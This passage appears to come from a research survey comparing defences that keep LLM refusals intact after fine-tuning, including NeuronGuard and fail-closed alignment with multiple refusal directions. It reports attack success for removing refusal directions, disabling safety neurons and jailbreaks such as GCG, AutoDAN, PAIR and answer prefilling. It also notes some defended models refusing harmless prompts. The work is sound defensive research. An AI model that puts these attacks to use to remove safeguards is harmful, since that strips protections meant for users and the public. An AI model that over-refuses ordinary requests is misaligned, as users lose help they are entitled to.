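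After ordinary training on Alpaca instructions, this repair cut the attack success rate of a Llama 3 model from 55% to 14%, measured by keywords. After training on GSM8K, it cut the rate only from 58% to 45%, while maths accuracy fell by one point. The improvement on GSM8K looks larger in GPT-4o's ratings, with average harmfulness falling from 3.95 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The two measures can differ because a keyword search counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. On questions about controversial politics, for example, the keyword search gave an attack success rate of 72%, while GPT-4o rated the answers 1.10, close to the minimum. Zhao and colleagues also used keywords, so their figures of 41% and 79% may overstate the harm done by the maths training.

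A third approach is to retrain a small part of the model. Zhang and colleagues do this in *SLDR* with a two-layer correction that needs only 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. Most of the training sets in their main test contained harmful examples. After training on clean data, only 1.6% of the unrepaired model's answers were harmful, so the damage from ordinary fine-tuning evidently varies widely between experiments.

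The choice of layers made little difference. Training the other layers left harmful answers at 0.9% in Qwen 2.5 and 0.2% in Mistral, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% for the chosen pair of layers. The repair did little against jailbreaks. The share of harmful answers fell from 66.8% to 61.5% for an attack that uses Zulu, and from 18.2% to 15.5% for jailbreaks collected from social media.

*NeST* reused the neuron clusters from its original models to repair ten downstream models (versions adapted by further fine-tuning), and attack success fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. This suggests that a list of neurons can remain useful after the weights change, although this test also lacked a random-neuron control. The result does not show that refusals trained before the adaptation would have survived it.

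All these later repairs depend on someone applying them. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can apply them every time and filter the customers' data beforehand, but it can't do either for a model that people download and train themselves.

### When refusal depends on a few neurons

If refusal depends on a few neurons, someone who can edit the model can disable them without needing a jailbreak. Spreading refusal across more of the model should make this harder. Suppose a model has $n$ separate mechanisms, each enough on its own to make it refuse, and an attack defeats each with probability $a$. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds with probability $a^n$. With $a = 0.5$, the attack succeeds 50% of the time against one mechanism and about 3% of the time against five.

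Eswar and colleagues' audit suggested that many sets of rows can each produce refusal. But a model that could refuse in several ways may still rely on one. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed a single refusal direction from the hidden states of four chat models. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Coalson and Hong call these models "fail-open" because a single failure can make them comply. Six kinds of jailbreak also reduced activity along this direction, by up to 83%, so spreading refusal across several directions might protect against jailbreaks as well as edits to the model.

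### NeuronGuard: refusing without the safety neurons

According to *NeuronGuard*, SafeNeuron (2026) freezes the safety neurons during preference training so that other neurons have to do the learning. But the frozen neurons still affect the model's output, so if they already make it refuse, the loss is low and the other neurons receive only a weak training signal.

NeuronGuard avoids this problem by switching the safety neurons off during training. It fits a linear classifier at each layer to separate 750 harmful prompts from 750 harmless ones, and selects the 5% of neurons with the largest weights. It then runs each harmful prompt $x$ through the model twice, once normally and once with the selected neurons set to zero. The safety loss has three parts:

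$$\mathcal{L}_{safe} = \mathrm{CE}\big(y_{ref},\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(y_{ref},\, p_{abl}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(p_{abl}\,\|\,p\big).$$

Here $y_{ref}$ is a fixed refusal, and $p$ and $p_{abl}$ are the model's predictions with the selected neurons on and off. The first term trains the normal model to refuse. The second trains it to refuse without the selected neurons, which forces other neurons to learn the behaviour. The third penalises differences between the two sets of predictions. Every 200 steps, the method fits new classifiers, so neurons that have started producing refusals may be switched off next.

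The developer trains the model on a new task at the same time. When the task gradient and the safety gradient conflict, the method picks one of them at random, $g_1$, and removes the part that opposes the other, $g_2$:

$$\hat g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2.$$

For example, if $g_1 = (2, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(1.5, 1.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_2$, so to a first approximation a step along it no longer affects the other objective.

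The table gives attack success in percent after training on film-review sentiment. The jailbreak columns show the most successful of five attacks.

| Model | Neurons disabled: no defence | Neurons disabled: SafeNeuron | Neurons disabled: *NeuronGuard* | Jailbreak: no defence | Jailbreak: SafeNeuron | Jailbreak: *NeuronGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 89 | 22 | 4 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
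| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 83 | 21 | 2 | 41 | 10 | 1 |
| Falcon 3, 7B | 81 | 28 | 2 | 30 | 6 | 1 |

When Llama was trained on refusals without switching off any neurons, attacks that disabled neurons succeeded 71% of the time. This is strong evidence that ordinary refusal training does not spread safety across more neurons. Switching off a fixed list of neurons during training lowered attack success to 29%, so refreshing the list matters too. Attackers who knew how the defence worked and searched again for safety neurons succeeded at most 9% of the time.

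The contribution of each part of the loss is less clear. Leaving out the third term raised attack success to 78%, higher than with refusal training alone, although the model was still learning to refuse with its safety neurons off. Leaving out the gradient correction gave 80%, but accuracy on the sentiment task also fell to 59%, where guessing would score about 50%, so that training run had largely failed.

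*NeuronGuard* includes a proof that the defence lowers an upper bound on attack success, but the proof fits the method poorly. It assumes that an attack succeeds if it exploits any one of $s$ safety neurons, which has probability $1-(1-\alpha)^s$ when each is exploitable with probability $\alpha$. Adding safety neurons would then make the model easier to attack, whereas redundant safety mechanisms should make it harder, because an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

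The experiments also leave side effects largely unmeasured. The safety loss contains no harmless prompts, and the researchers test ordinary ability only on the tasks they used in training. Llama lost one to three points on these tasks, and Qwen lost up to seven. A model could score this well on them and still refuse many harmless requests of other kinds.

### Fail-closed alignment: several refusal directions

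Coalson and Hong spread refusal across directions in the hidden state instead of neurons. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it while the model processes harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse without it. Then they look for the next direction and repeat the process, ten times in all. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first $k$ directions, the hidden state becomes

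$$h' = h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h.$$

Removing all the earlier directions prevents the model from returning to one it has already learned. In each round, the researchers train the model on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts, on which it should stay close to its original predictions.

Across five models and six jailbreaks, average attack success against the fail-closed models was 1.6%, down from about 28%. The strongest baseline, latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to withstand harmful disturbances to its activations, reduced it to 2.1%. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, but the fail-closed models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 77.6% for LAT. Three of the attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) targeted each defended model directly, which makes this a more demanding test than most neuron-tuning repairs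 have undergone.

The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. After training, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to only 1%. In a version trained with only the latest direction removed each time, the share rose to 97%. The fail-closed model's redundancy had limits, though. Removing a separately optimised refusal direction still led it to answer 17% of harmful requests, and at least 83% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could write the first few words of its answer.

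Spreading out the directions also made the models less dependent on particular neurons. In three of the four original models, disabling safety neurons could raise attack success to 85% while reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. The fail-closed versions lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success reached 85%. An attacker could still remove much of the safety, but would be left with a less capable model.

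### Concentrating safety or spreading it

Concentrated repairs require much less training. SN-Tune makes one pass over 50 refusals, whereas Coalson and Hong train on almost 10,000 examples in each of ten rounds, with about twice the usual computation per update. They estimate that fewer rounds, less data and LoRA could together cut the computation by a factor of about eight. In *NeuronGuard*, the main computational burden is finding the neurons again. Refreshing the list every 50 steps instead of every 200 cut attack success from 4% to 1% when neurons were disabled, but training took three times as long.

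A short list of neurons is also easier to inspect. A developer can check whether new training has changed those neurons and restore them if it has, as Yi and colleagues do. When safety is spread out, the developer has no such list to check. In Coalson and Hong's Llama 3, the last five of the ten directions were hardly active on harmful prompts, and the researchers suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways their search for directions cannot detect.

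The effect on ordinary abilities is harder to compare. Coalson and Hong's models lost only about half a point of average accuracy on general tasks, but some became more cautious. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 went from answering all 50 harmless *XSTest* prompts to answering 76% of them. With *NeuronGuard*, switching off 25% of neurons during training instead of 5% eliminated the remaining successful attacks but cut accuracy on the sentiment task from 92% to 84%.

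The two designs also differ in how much refusal relies on neurons that ordinary tasks use. RSN-Tune keeps refusal away from these neurons so that new training is less likely to disturb it. Spreading refusal probably involves more of them, but the model can lose some and still refuse. Neither NeuronGuard nor Coalson and Hong report fine-tuning a finished model on another task, so it is unclear which design would keep more of its safety. A direct test would apply each design to a separate copy of one model, train both copies on the same maths problems and compare their refusals.

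The choice should depend heavily on who can change the weights. If a company keeps the weights private, users cannot disable neurons, and the company can repeat a repair that takes little compute after each round of fine-tuning. Spreading safety out could still help such a company against jailbreaks. Spreading it out is more valuable when the weights are public, because nobody can make users reapply a repair. But people who download a model can also train it on harmful examples, and neither NeuronGuard nor Coalson and Hong tested their defences against such training.
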